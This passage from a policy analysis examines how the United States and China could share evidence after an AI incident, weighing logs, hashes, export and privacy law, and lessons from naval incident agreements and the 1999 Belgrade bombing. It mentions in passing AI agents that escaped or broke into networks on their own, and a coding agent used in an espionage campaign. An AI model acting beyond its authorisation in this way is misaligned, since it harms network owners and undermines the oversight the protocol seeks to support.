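Past disputes suggest that neither would. China refused to take part in the South China Sea arbitration and rejected the award in 2016. The United States stopped accepting the International Court's general jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua brought a case against it. Its refusal to approve new judges has kept the World Trade Organization's appeals body from working since 2019. A state that takes part may still not comply. Albania took part in the Corfu case but did not settle the compensation claim until the 1990s.

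Still, the United States and China have accepted outside rulings on narrower questions. They have brought dozens of trade complaints against each other at the WTO, and China abolished its export quotas on rare earths in 2015 after losing a case brought by the United States and others. But trade disputes are less sensitive than a suspected cyberattack, and the loser can usually settle with money.

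The dispute over India's Baglihar dam is a closer match, because it was technical and India and Pakistan had fought wars. Pakistan objected to the dam's design under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which sends such questions to a neutral expert. The World Bank appointed a Swiss engineer, Raymond Lafitte, in 2005. Two years later he approved most of the design but required some changes, and both governments accepted his decision. The arrangement depended on both countries wanting to keep the treaty, and India suspended its participation in 2025 after a militant attack in Kashmir.

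The objection is therefore convincing against a judge who could declare one government guilty, but much less so against a technical referee with a short list of questions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a network of national AI safety institutes with the authority to pause development of a dangerous system. An incident referee would need far less power. It could decide whether a request falls within the protocol, whether a redaction belongs to an agreed category and whether a deadline has passed.

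The chemical convention's voting rule would help here as well. Each government could name one referee in advance, and the two referees could choose a third. If the responding state objected to a request for records on the agreed list, the investigators would go ahead unless two of the three referees upheld the objection within 48 hours. Neither government would have a formal veto, but the responding state could still refuse access. The investigators would then have to record the refusal and write their report from the evidence they had.

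## Which commitments would be kept

A government that promises to hand over logs does not yet know what will be in them, but after an incident it can read them before deciding whether to release them. If they contain evidence that clears the government, it will gladly release them with or without a protocol. The promise therefore matters only when the logs are damaging, for example because they contain an order to attack or a week of ignored warnings. The government will then weigh the harm from disclosure against the harm from breaking its word.

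A government's best reason to keep a commitment to share its logs is that it may need the other side's logs after the next incident. This incentive works fairly well for accidents, which both countries can expect to have, but badly for a covert attack, because a government that ordered one stands to lose more from exposure than it could gain from later exchanges of logs.

Early deadlines can make commitments more likely to be kept. Agent logs can be far too long to read quickly, as METR found at OpenAI, so a company that has to lodge hashes of its logs within days will usually do it before anyone knows whether the logs help or hurt its case. Negotiators should put as many duties as they can into that early period.

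### Why an innocent state might refuse

Even a state with nothing to hide about an incident has other secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model two states, one that could secretly build forbidden weapons and one that watches it. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state could use what it learns to win a war or an arms race. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more openness than the watched state can safely allow.

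Some invented numbers show how the lower limit on inspection works. Suppose the watched state would lose 10 points if the agreement ended and 1 point for each year of secret arming. Each year of arming has a one-in-ten chance of success, which is worth 60 points. Before counting the risk of losing the agreement, a year of cheating gains the state 5 points on average, so it will cheat unless the chance of exposure is at least 50%. In the model, success always becomes known, which accounts for 10 percentage points of that 50%. Inspectors therefore have to catch about 44% of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If inspections that thorough would also show where the state's defences are weak, it will refuse them.

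Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and had no weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003, yet it obstructed inspectors for years. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials still took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Koblentz found no evidence for the conventional explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he was armed.

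Narrower inspections can make an agreement possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections at their own sites either. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 gave inspectors less access. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

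A fact-finding protocol bans no weapons, but its evidence raises the same difficulty:

- **Model weights** are a terrible bargain, because even a full copy would not show who gave the model orders.
- **Logs** are a better one, because the agent's instructions and actions over a few hours may answer the main question. Those hours may also contain a working method of attack, so the holder will want to choose the extracts.
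- **Compute records** are fairly harmless for a single job. The full records of a Chinese data centre might show how many advanced chips it has, and whether any of them got around American export controls.

In the 1930s, the British Admiralty feared that inspections would reveal how far its stocks of war material had dwindled. A Chinese ministry might similarly refuse to open a data centre's records because they would show weakness, even if none of the computing jobs listed had anything to do with the incident.

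*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) connects the problem to technology that serves both civilian and military purposes. When the same technology is widely used in the economy and the armed forces, an inspector looking for one use is likely to learn about others. For example, the same cluster of chips may serve both a bank and a defence ministry.

Coe and Vaynman expect agreements to be easier when a state can learn enough about the other without its help, as spy satellites allowed in the Cold War. After an AI incident, the victim's server records provide some of the needed information, so the requesting state can limit its questions to what only the other side knows.

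### When silence looks like guilt

States would disclose their evidence even without a duty to do so, according to a well-known argument. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) analyses a salesman who can hide facts about his product but cannot lie about them. A sensible buyer assumes that anything hidden is bad, so the salesman's best strategy is to reveal everything. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had given essentially the same argument a year earlier.

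CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains why economists call this "unravelling". In an AI incident, a state whose logs contain no mistakes would release them. Observers would then know that a silent state's logs contain at least one mistake, so a state that had made a small mistake would do better to release its logs too, before anyone suspected something worse. The same reasoning would then apply to a state that had made a serious mistake. In the end, only a state whose logs contain an order to attack would have any reason to stay silent, and everyone would infer the order from its silence.

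The argument holds only if evidence is easy to disclose and hard to fake, and observers can tell when somebody is withholding it. AI logs often meet none of these conditions. They contain secrets, their owner may have edited them, and the other side may not know whether they still exist. A state with damaging logs can therefore pretend that the company deleted them on schedule. A duty to list the surviving records within days would make that excuse harder to use.

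Silence can also be safer when a state can't predict how its audience will react. A log that proves an American agent broke in on its own also shows that American agents can do so without help. Beijing might be relieved or more alarmed than before.

Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, shows that someone who expects to have bad news later may hide some good news now, so that later silence doesn't give the bad news away. If incidents recur, a government might likewise refuse to release harmless logs so that it is free to refuse in a worse case. Routine exchanges after minor incidents would work against this habit, because it is hard for a government to build a reputation for never sharing logs while regularly sharing some.

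How much a refusal reveals depends on how often innocent states would refuse too. Suppose an official in Beijing thinks it equally likely that Washington is responsible for an attack and that it is innocent. These figures are illustrative:

| What Beijing asks for | Responsible state refuses | Innocent state refuses | Probability of responsibility after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something valuable, such as full access to a model | 90% | 60% | 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% |
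| Something cheap, such as a hash | 90% | 10% | 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 90% |

Refusing the valuable item barely changes the official's mind. Even five such refusals, each counted as separate evidence, would raise the probability only to about 88%, and a single refusal of the low-value item would raise it further. The five refusals would not really be separate evidence, since the same secrecy could explain them all.

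Small disclosures that place little burden on a state are worth more in a protocol than large ones. An innocent state has little reason to withhold them and can avoid suspicion by making them.

However, a guilty state can also see that refusing looks suspicious, so it might lodge the hash of a doctored log and refuse only 30% of the time instead of 90%. A refusal would then raise the probability that it was responsible to 75%, and compliance would lower it only to about 44%. Beijing should value a hash for holding Washington to one version of the logs, not as proof of innocence.

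### What Chinese law allows

A government may sincerely intend to share evidence but find that its own laws prevent it. China's Data Security Law bans giving data stored in China to foreign courts and police without approval. The country's state secrets law, revised in 2024, also gives officials broad grounds to classify records. If an AI agent had worked for a ministry, its logs probably could not legally be shown to an American.

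Beijing also objects when foreign authorities go directly to its companies. According to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities (2026), China's justice ministry ruled on 19 August that the European Union had exercised improper extraterritorial jurisdiction in a subsidy inquiry into the retailer JD.com. The ministry objected to the cross-border investigative methods the EU had used on Chinese entities. American investigators who wrote to a Chinese AI laboratory could expect a similar response, so requests would have to go from one government to the other.

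New export rules would affect AI more directly. On 16 October China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that exporters had to start registering certain transfers that day, pending final rules. The public could comment until 15 November. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of two things:

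- large models trained on key sensitive national data;
- agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

It would also restrict exports of models of any size trained on a broader category of "important data", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

Under the draft, foreigners could still use a controlled model through a website, an app or a programming interface, but putting the model on a server abroad would count as an export, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). American investigators could therefore run black-box tests on a Chinese model without a licence, at least if the company already offered it online. Sending its weights to Singapore for a replay could require a licence, or be illegal if the model fell into a prohibited category. The draft does not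 specifically address incident investigations, and it is unclear how officials would treat foreign experts who read logs in Shanghai.

China's ban would cover defence agents, which an American inquiry might most want to examine. But the commerce ministry promises simplified licensing for open-source exports and for Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, which shows that Beijing can make exceptions. A protocol would need an exception for incident evidence.

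### What American law allows

American export rules can also block a transfer. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that researchers may have to check the Commerce Control List, which includes items such as encryption software. An agent's method of breaking into a network may resemble controlled hacking technology. However, since 2022 the controls on technology for "intrusion software" have exempted information that responders need to exchange to fix a cyber incident. Negotiators could use this precedent to ask for a similar exemption for investigating how an incident happened.

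Privacy law would restrict the sharing of logs more in some incidents than in others. The July agents were running an internal test, so most of their logs contained no customers' conversations. If a customer's agent had done the damage, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 might have stopped the company from giving the logs' contents to a foreign government, although it is unsettled how far that law covers conversations with an AI model. A Justice Department rule from 2025 also restricts access from China to large collections of Americans' sensitive personal data. Investigators could avoid many of these restrictions by asking only for an agent's commands.

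Trade-secret law limits what the US government can do with a company's records once it has them. A federal employee who discloses confidential business information without legal authority commits a crime. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that the government may also owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets it promised to protect. A company can usually agree to disclosure, so signing a contract with each major developer in advance would remove much of the problem.

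### Can either government make its companies cooperate?

The US government has less power over its AI laboratories than the Chinese government has over its own. In a criminal investigation, US prosecutors can obtain a company's records with a warrant or subpoena, but no federal law requires an AI developer to produce logs for a joint inquiry with another state. A president can promise cooperation without Congress, as in September, but that promise does not by itself bind OpenAI.

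Companies may cooperate voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it gave METR access, but they may be less willing to do the same for a Chinese ministry. A company facing lawsuits, a falling share price or accusations of helping a foreign power would have good reason to wait for a court order.

In China, the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work, and regulators can demand records from AI companies under several other laws. Beijing could probably get an ordinary company's logs within hours. An American investigator would be only partly reassured by this, because a government that can order a company to produce its logs may also be able to order it to change them. Local officials or a military laboratory might also resist handing over logs, even if the foreign ministry had promised to share them.

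The two countries also have an agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases, in force since 2001. It gives investigators a lawful way to request evidence, but either country can refuse on grounds such as sovereignty or security, and those grounds could cover nearly every serious AI incident.

A fact-finding protocol would need some domestic law to back it, since otherwise a company's refusal to cooperate could cause a government to break its commitments. At a minimum, each country should require its developers to preserve agent logs, let an authorised office obtain them after an incident, and permit that office to share agreed extracts.

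### Voluntary, reciprocal or binding

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for the sake of its own security and the two exchange information about threats and testing methods. He does not expect them to trust each other. He argues that in a serious technical conversation, officials can often tell whether the other side understands a risk and has worked on it, even if they can't tell whether it will keep its promises.

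This approach suits preparation better than investigation. American and Chinese specialists could compare log formats without revealing anything sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues find that shared protocols and research on verification may be good areas for rivals to cooperate on. They note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information, and the United States stood to gain from safer Soviet weapons. But after an incident, a government that shares only what serves its interests can withhold damaging evidence.

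Chinese experts put more weight on reciprocity. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views appear in the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, wants mutual exchange on incident reporting and model evaluation. She says China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments or compliance systems designed by the United States alone. She would limit cooperation to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and she warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange.

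Reciprocal rules are reasonable but can affect the two states unequally. The best-documented escapes of 2026 involved American models, so if that pattern continued, the United States would receive more requests than it made. In the espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent, the suspected operators were linked to China and the logs belonged to an American company. An American promise to share logs would have let Beijing see some of the evidence against people it might be protecting. Both states would find it easier to accept equal duties to preserve and list evidence than equal numbers of disclosures.

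A good argument for binding duties is that voluntary cooperation disappears when it becomes burdensome. Gomez and colleagues doubt that developers will share the data investigators need unless the law requires it, and the draft treaty on superintelligence would go much further, with challenge inspections and penalties. Even a binding promise needs someone willing to object when a state breaks it. The National Institute for Public Policy, or NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington tends to tolerate violations of arms agreements in order to protect the agreements. A more hopeful analysis in the security journal War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

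It seems most workable for the two governments to make political rather than legal promises to each other, and for each to bind its own companies through domestic law. Matching domestic rules would give China reciprocity without an American-run system and would not require the Senate to ratify a treaty. They would do little about military AI agents, which neither government is likely to place under such rules.

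### Lessons from confidential reporting

Other industries have tried both voluntary and compulsory reporting. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare nine such industries in the United States. Aviation's voluntary system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Aviation workers send their reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone.

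American railways copied the system, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Confidentiality apparently isn't enough if companies see little benefit. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join readily either, because they compete fiercely and already share little about their models.

Legal protection matters to the people who report incidents. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court. Companies that fear lawsuits may also deliberately keep fewer records, which is a serious danger for an AI protocol if every log can become evidence against the laboratory that owns it. A protocol should require a minimum set of logs and keep investigators' copies out of ordinary lawsuits as far as each country's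 law allows.

Compulsory reporting has also had some success. One study found that American laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. But some of those laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw about 13% fewer complaints about breaches. A "national security" exemption in an AI protocol would be far broader.

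Wei and Heim find that systems rarely succeed at both learning and accountability, because people who expect punishment stop volunteering information. The United States and China could therefore use separate arrangements for the two purposes. In one, engineers would exchange accounts of near misses, on the understanding that neither government would use them to make accusations. The other would handle disputed incidents and impose firm duties to produce evidence.

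Anonymity would not transfer well, however. A pilot is one of many thousands, but in a two-country exchange, each side knows where the other's reports come from. Either government could also use a frank account of a near miss to find its rival's weaknesses. The exchange would have to start with incidents that companies had already fixed and probably published.

### From likeliest to least likely

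No one has tested these commitments between Washington and Beijing, so ranking them by how likely they are to be kept is a judgement based on what each would require a state to give up, what the law allows and how rivals have behaved in other fields.

1. **Stop deleting relevant logs.** Nothing leaves the country, and the government keeps its choice about what to show. The weakness is that the other side can't see a breach when it happens.
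2. **Lodge hashes and list the surviving records.** This reveals very little and falls due before anyone has read all the evidence. An innocent state would find a refusal hard to explain.
3. **Give notice of an incident that the other side has already noticed.** Both governments have promised a channel, and silence would only feed suspicion. A state is much less likely to report an incident that its rival has missed.
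4. **Allow black-box tests of a released model.** Foreigners can often run these already, and China's draft export rules leave online access alone.
5. **Show an agent's instructions and actions for a few agreed hours.** After a real accident, the responding state has much to gain from this. It also has to expose some secrets and possibly some negligence, and it may need legal permission and a company's consent.
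6. **Produce the compute records for one named job.** They would support the logs, but they might identify a customer or reveal restricted chips. A request for a whole data centre's records would almost certainly fail.
7. **Replay an unreleased model and let investigators question staff.** A replay shows a rival what the model can do, and an engineer's unrehearsed answer may create a new problem. Each government would want to control both.
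8. **Open the logs of military or intelligence agents.** These could reveal targets and methods. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the two countries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, but better communication does not require either side to produce files.
9. **Hand over model weights or a full training history.** Innocent and guilty states would both refuse, so a refusal would reveal almost nothing about the incident.

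Willingness to show the agent's instructions is the form of cooperation most likely to distinguish an innocent government from a guilty one. A government that ordered an attack might still freeze its logs, lodge hashes of edited files and answer the telephone promptly, since none of this would expose the order. If it refused to show a few hours of instructions even under supervision, after its rival had offered to protect the secrets in them, the rival would have better grounds for suspicion than if it had refused to hand over a model.

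## Keeping technical findings apart from the wider rivalry

An inquiry can fail for reasons unrelated to its evidence. A government angry about Taiwan may suspend the talks through which the investigators work. It may instead keep the talks open but withhold the logs until it gets a concession, a tactic called linkage. Or the experts may do their work and the leaders ignore it, as has happened so far with the China Eastern crash. Preventing one of these failures may not prevent the others. For example, a channel run by engineers might survive a crisis over Taiwan but still produce findings that no minister believes.

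### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships sometimes bumped into each other, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists sets out how it works:

- Ships watching the other side's vessels keep a safe distance and use agreed signals when they manoeuvre nearby.
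- Ships and aircraft do not simulate attacks, and pilots do not perform aerobatics over ships.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- Information about an incident goes through the naval attachés in the two capitals.
- The two sides meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

A protocol signed in 1973 also banned simulated attacks on civilian ships. The agreement created no joint inquiry and gave neither side a right to the other's records. Their absence mattered less than it would in an AI protocol, because both navies had usually been present at an incident and could bring their own evidence to the review.

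In 1980 the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and in April the US Navy had sent the USS Harlan County to observe Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans counted six violations of the agreement in eight days, and two more incidents followed. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponement. He said that the Soviets could call it a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish entertainment outside the capital, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

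In September 1983 Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage of Korean Air Lines Flight 007. Washington protested through the procedure set out in the Incidents at Sea Agreement. In Winkler (2016), *Trust Began with a Lie*, the American fleet commander recalls the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and says the harassment stopped. The agreement made the search safer, but it did not stop Moscow from concealing the flight recorders.

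Several things helped the reviews survive. One was secrecy, according to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute. The Americans even had a stamp reserving review papers for US and Soviet eyes only. In one meeting in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and promised to punish him. An American delegate quoted by Winkler thought that the Soviet Navy also valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. An AI protocol would benefit from institutions with a similar stake in it, perhaps two testing institutes whose standing at home depended partly on their contact with each other.

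Even under this agreement, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed the May 1985 review until November after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. A six-month delay was tolerable for a discussion of ship handling, but an AI agent's logs might not last that long. The reviews continued after the Cold War, and the two navies held one in Moscow in July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018).

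The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?* is more sceptical about the agreement. It argues that both governments cared mostly about reducing incidents in ways that suited their own strategies, and that the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing it. That seems a fair warning not to expect a protocol to create trust, but it also suggests that states can keep a limited agreement while remaining rivals.

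### What the United States and China suspended

The nearest US-China equivalent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998, which borrowed the idea of regular, confidential meetings. However, *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014), a report for the US Congress, notes that the agreement only arranged for the two sides to talk. It contained no procedure for communicating in a crisis. Rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft followed in 2014 and 2015.

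Both governments have interrupted their military contacts, often over matters unrelated to safety at sea:

| When | What stopped | Reason | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | The United States suspended military contacts and arms sales | The Tiananmen crackdown | Contacts in 1993, but not arms sales |
| May 1999 | China broke off military relations | The Belgrade embassy bombing | Both sides agreed to resume in January 2000 |
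| Spring 2001 | The United States limited contacts and approved them case by case | The collision near Hainan | High-level defence talks in late 2002 |
| October 2008 and January 2010 | China suspended military exchanges | US arms sales to Taiwan | Talks in early 2009, and maritime consultations in October 2010 |
| August 2022 | China cancelled the maritime consultations and other military talks | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Maritime consultations in April 2024 |

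The most recent recovery began when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military communication. The two countries' senior generals spoke in December, defence officials held policy talks in January, and the maritime group met on 3 and 4 April 2024. The group had last met in December 2021, according to *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety* (Clark, 2024). A channel between technical officials is poorly protected from politics if they need a presidential summit before they can talk again.

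Kan cites a 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses that helps explain this order. The Americans tended to start with working-level contacts and hoped understanding would spread upwards, while the Chinese wanted to agree on strategy before cooperating in practice. In 2011 a Chinese military researcher said that China saw trust as a requirement for transparency, while Western armed forces saw transparency as the way to build trust. Under a fact-finding protocol, states show each other records before they trust each other, so Beijing may find the premise odd.

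The two countries also disagree about what the maritime talks are for. China wants American surveillance near its coast to stop, and at a 2010 meeting its officers rejected the possibility of an accident, saying any collision would be America's fault. According to the Naval Institute article, the Soviet agreement bound the two governments, while the Chinese one bound only the defence ministries, and Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contact. The article also quotes an American admiral who believed that Chinese crews had orders to act aggressively. Better procedures can reduce misunderstandings but do little to prevent conduct that a government wants.

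The defence telephone link has a similarly mixed record. Washington formally proposed it in 2004, and the two sides signed an agreement in 2008. American commanders first used the link that May to discuss relief flights after the Sichuan earthquake. The US defence secretary did not use it in March 2009, when Chinese ships harassed an American surveillance vessel. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) says the US military reportedly used the link in 2020 to reassure Chinese commanders who feared an American attack.

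For now, the maritime talks are running normally. The two militaries held an annual session and a working group in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the same three days, so we can infer little from this about how the talks would fare when relations are strained.

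### The 2001 collision

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island of Hainan, where China detained the 24 crew members for 11 days.

The American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific. On a visit to China in 1997, he told Chinese officers that he had wished he had their telephone number during an earlier crisis over Taiwan. Kan reports that in 2001 the foreign ministry and the Chinese military would not answer or return his calls, so neither his personal contacts nor the civilian channel helped him.

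Chinese officials may have been waiting for their leaders to decide what to say. If so, a better-equipped hotline would have gone unanswered too. An AI protocol could reduce this risk by giving a named office standing permission to acknowledge a notice and order a freeze before its government has settled on an explanation.

China also held the plane, which was the best physical evidence. President Jiang Zemin demanded an apology and compensation. China released the crew after the two governments negotiated the wording of a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. The plane did not leave China until July, and no joint inquiry established which pilot had caused the collision.

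### The Belgrade explanation

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The UN Security Council met at China's request about ten hours later. The United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest* (1999) records that China's representative accused NATO of a flagrant attack. China did not answer calls on the presidential hotline.

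Washington investigated by itself. A memo in the CIA's *Delegation to Go to Beijing Regarding Chinese Embassy Belgrade Bombing* (1999) shows officials on 2 June discussing a "rollout strategy" for the results, including who should present them and when. Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, took the explanation to Beijing in the middle of the month. The Nautilus Institute's *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999) reproduces his presentation. American officials had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and he described three failures:

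1. The method used to locate the agency's building was badly flawed.
2. The databases that should have caught the error did not have the embassy's correct address.
3. Nobody noticed either mistake when reviewing the target.

China did not believe him. Its foreign minister said the government and people could not accept that the bombing was a mistake, according to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*, and called for severe punishment of those responsible. State television broadcast a 15-minute rebuttal, The Independent reported, and Pickering's team replied that it had no other explanation.

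The explanation was unlikely to be believed even before Pickering arrived. Zhang Zhongyun, a professor at the Communist Party's main school for officials, told the South China Morning Post that if the Americans had bombed the embassy deliberately, they would keep the truth secret and invent an excuse. If it was a mistake, he said, they should punish somebody. To someone who held this view, a truthful account of a bureaucratic blunder would look much like the excuse he expected.

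Instead of only giving Chinese experts a presentation, a protocol could have let them examine the map, the target file and the dates on the database entries, and question the people who had prepared them. This might have persuaded the experts that the officers had chosen the wrong building, but China's leaders would have been much harder to persuade because they had already accused NATO in public and there were angry crowds outside the American embassy.

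The two governments repaired some of the damage without agreeing on the cause. The United States paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured and agreed to pay another $28 million for the building. The CIA later dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. DVIDS's *U.S., China to Resume Military Relations* (2000) reports that the two sides agreed in January 2000 to resume military relations. An AI protocol should likewise allow compensation without an admission of intent, so that a dispute about the findings need not delay everything else.

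### An AI dialogue among the tariffs

The current AI dialogue began inside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September round as consultations on economic and trade issues led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent, and mentions AI in a single sentence at the end. In November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was also preparing for the next summit, where trade was on the agenda.

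This arrangement makes linkage easier, because the person who receives a request for logs may also be negotiating tariffs. The timetable adds to the incentive. Stanciuc reported in September that the tariff truce and China's suspension of rare-earth export controls were both due to expire on 10 November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the governments have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027. Under the 14-day deadline suggested earlier for access to evidence, a request made on 27 December would fall due on the day the truce ends. Either side could then offer to cooperate on the evidence request in return for concessions on the truce, or the reverse.

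Leaving chip export controls out of the September talks removed the most obvious thing to trade for evidence. But Stanciuc notes that these controls are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen, and friction over chips continued around the Shenzhen summit. *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, predicted that export controls would come up in any US-China talks on AI. It advised negotiators to accept some complaints as unavoidable and move on quickly to shared interests. This advice is sensible for a regular meeting but harder to follow when one side has logs that the other urgently needs.

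There is also a good case for leaving economic officials in charge. Bessent and He speak for their leaders on subjects both countries care about, and they have reasons to keep meeting even when military talks stop. When China retaliated for Pelosi's visit in 2022, the talks it cancelled or suspended did not include those on economic policy. The US treasury secretary met a Chinese vice-premier in Zurich the following January, more than a year before the maritime consultations resumed. In 1999 China broke off talks on joining the World Trade Organization after the Belgrade bombing, but the two countries reached a deal that November, while military relations were still suspended.

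Bessent may also be able to protect an incident channel from domestic opponents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. As a powerful treasury secretary, Bessent can present the channel as a practical way to avoid a serious misunderstanding. A technical agency would have less influence if the White House turned against the channel.

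Economic talks therefore seem less vulnerable to a military crisis but more vulnerable to a trade war. Their officials may also want to suppress a finding that threatens a deal. A reasonable division would let Bessent and He, or their successors, maintain the agreement and settle refusals, while a separate office handles the evidence. That office should not report to anyone negotiating tariffs or chip controls.

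### Six safeguards

Elmgren and Koh favour a **civilian host** for notification, because military bodies are especially sensitive to political shocks. The suspensions of military contacts support their reasoning. However, China's retaliation in 2022 also covered talks on climate change, drugs and legal assistance, and in July 2024 China suspended arms-control talks run by diplomats because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. A government can cancel civilian meetings as easily as military ones, and it can also declare that an incident concerns defence and take it away from the civilian office.

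Routine meetings let officials answer a call without implying a crisis. The Incidents at Sea reviews are the best evidence for them, partly because Washington would have lost its own chance to complain if it had stayed away in 1980. Fixing the dates in the protocol would make a cancellation more conspicuous. But regular meetings do more to keep a channel open than to make the talks useful, since a determined government could still send officials with instructions to repeat a statement and offer nothing. Between 2007 and 2011, the US-China maritime consultations missed a whole year of meetings and at other times turned into arguments about whether American surveillance should take place at all.

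**Automatic first steps**, namely freezing the relevant records and lodging their hashes with the other state, would preserve the evidence even when the two governments aren't talking. They are also among the promises that governments are most likely to keep. Domestic law should require the company to act as soon as the agreed condition is met, without an order from a minister. Military relations stayed broken for more than eight months after the Belgrade bombing, so the freeze should last until both sides release it or an inquiry ends. A government could evade the rule by telling a company that its case falls under a national security exemption, or by secretly destroying the files, though hashes already lodged with the other side would at least expose the destruction later.

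**A ban on using the evidence for sanctions or prosecution** would make a company's lawyers less afraid to release logs. Aviation's no-blame rule and the privacy of the naval reviews offer some support for this approach, although neither has been tested in a dispute where the evidence might identify a state's hackers. The ban would be easy to evade, because an official who reads an account name in a log could ask an intelligence agency to identify the owner from other sources, then claim never to have used the log.

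Immunity rules in American criminal law offer a partial answer. When prosecutors compel a witness to testify under immunity, they cannot use the testimony or any leads from it against that witness. If they later prosecute the witness, they must show that their evidence came from an independent source. Each government could lodge a hash of the evidence it already had before opening the other's files, so that it could later prove what it held beforehand. It would still have to let a referee inspect some of this material if the other side alleged a breach, which intelligence services would dislike. A president's promise also could not stop Congress from passing sanctions or a private victim from suing.

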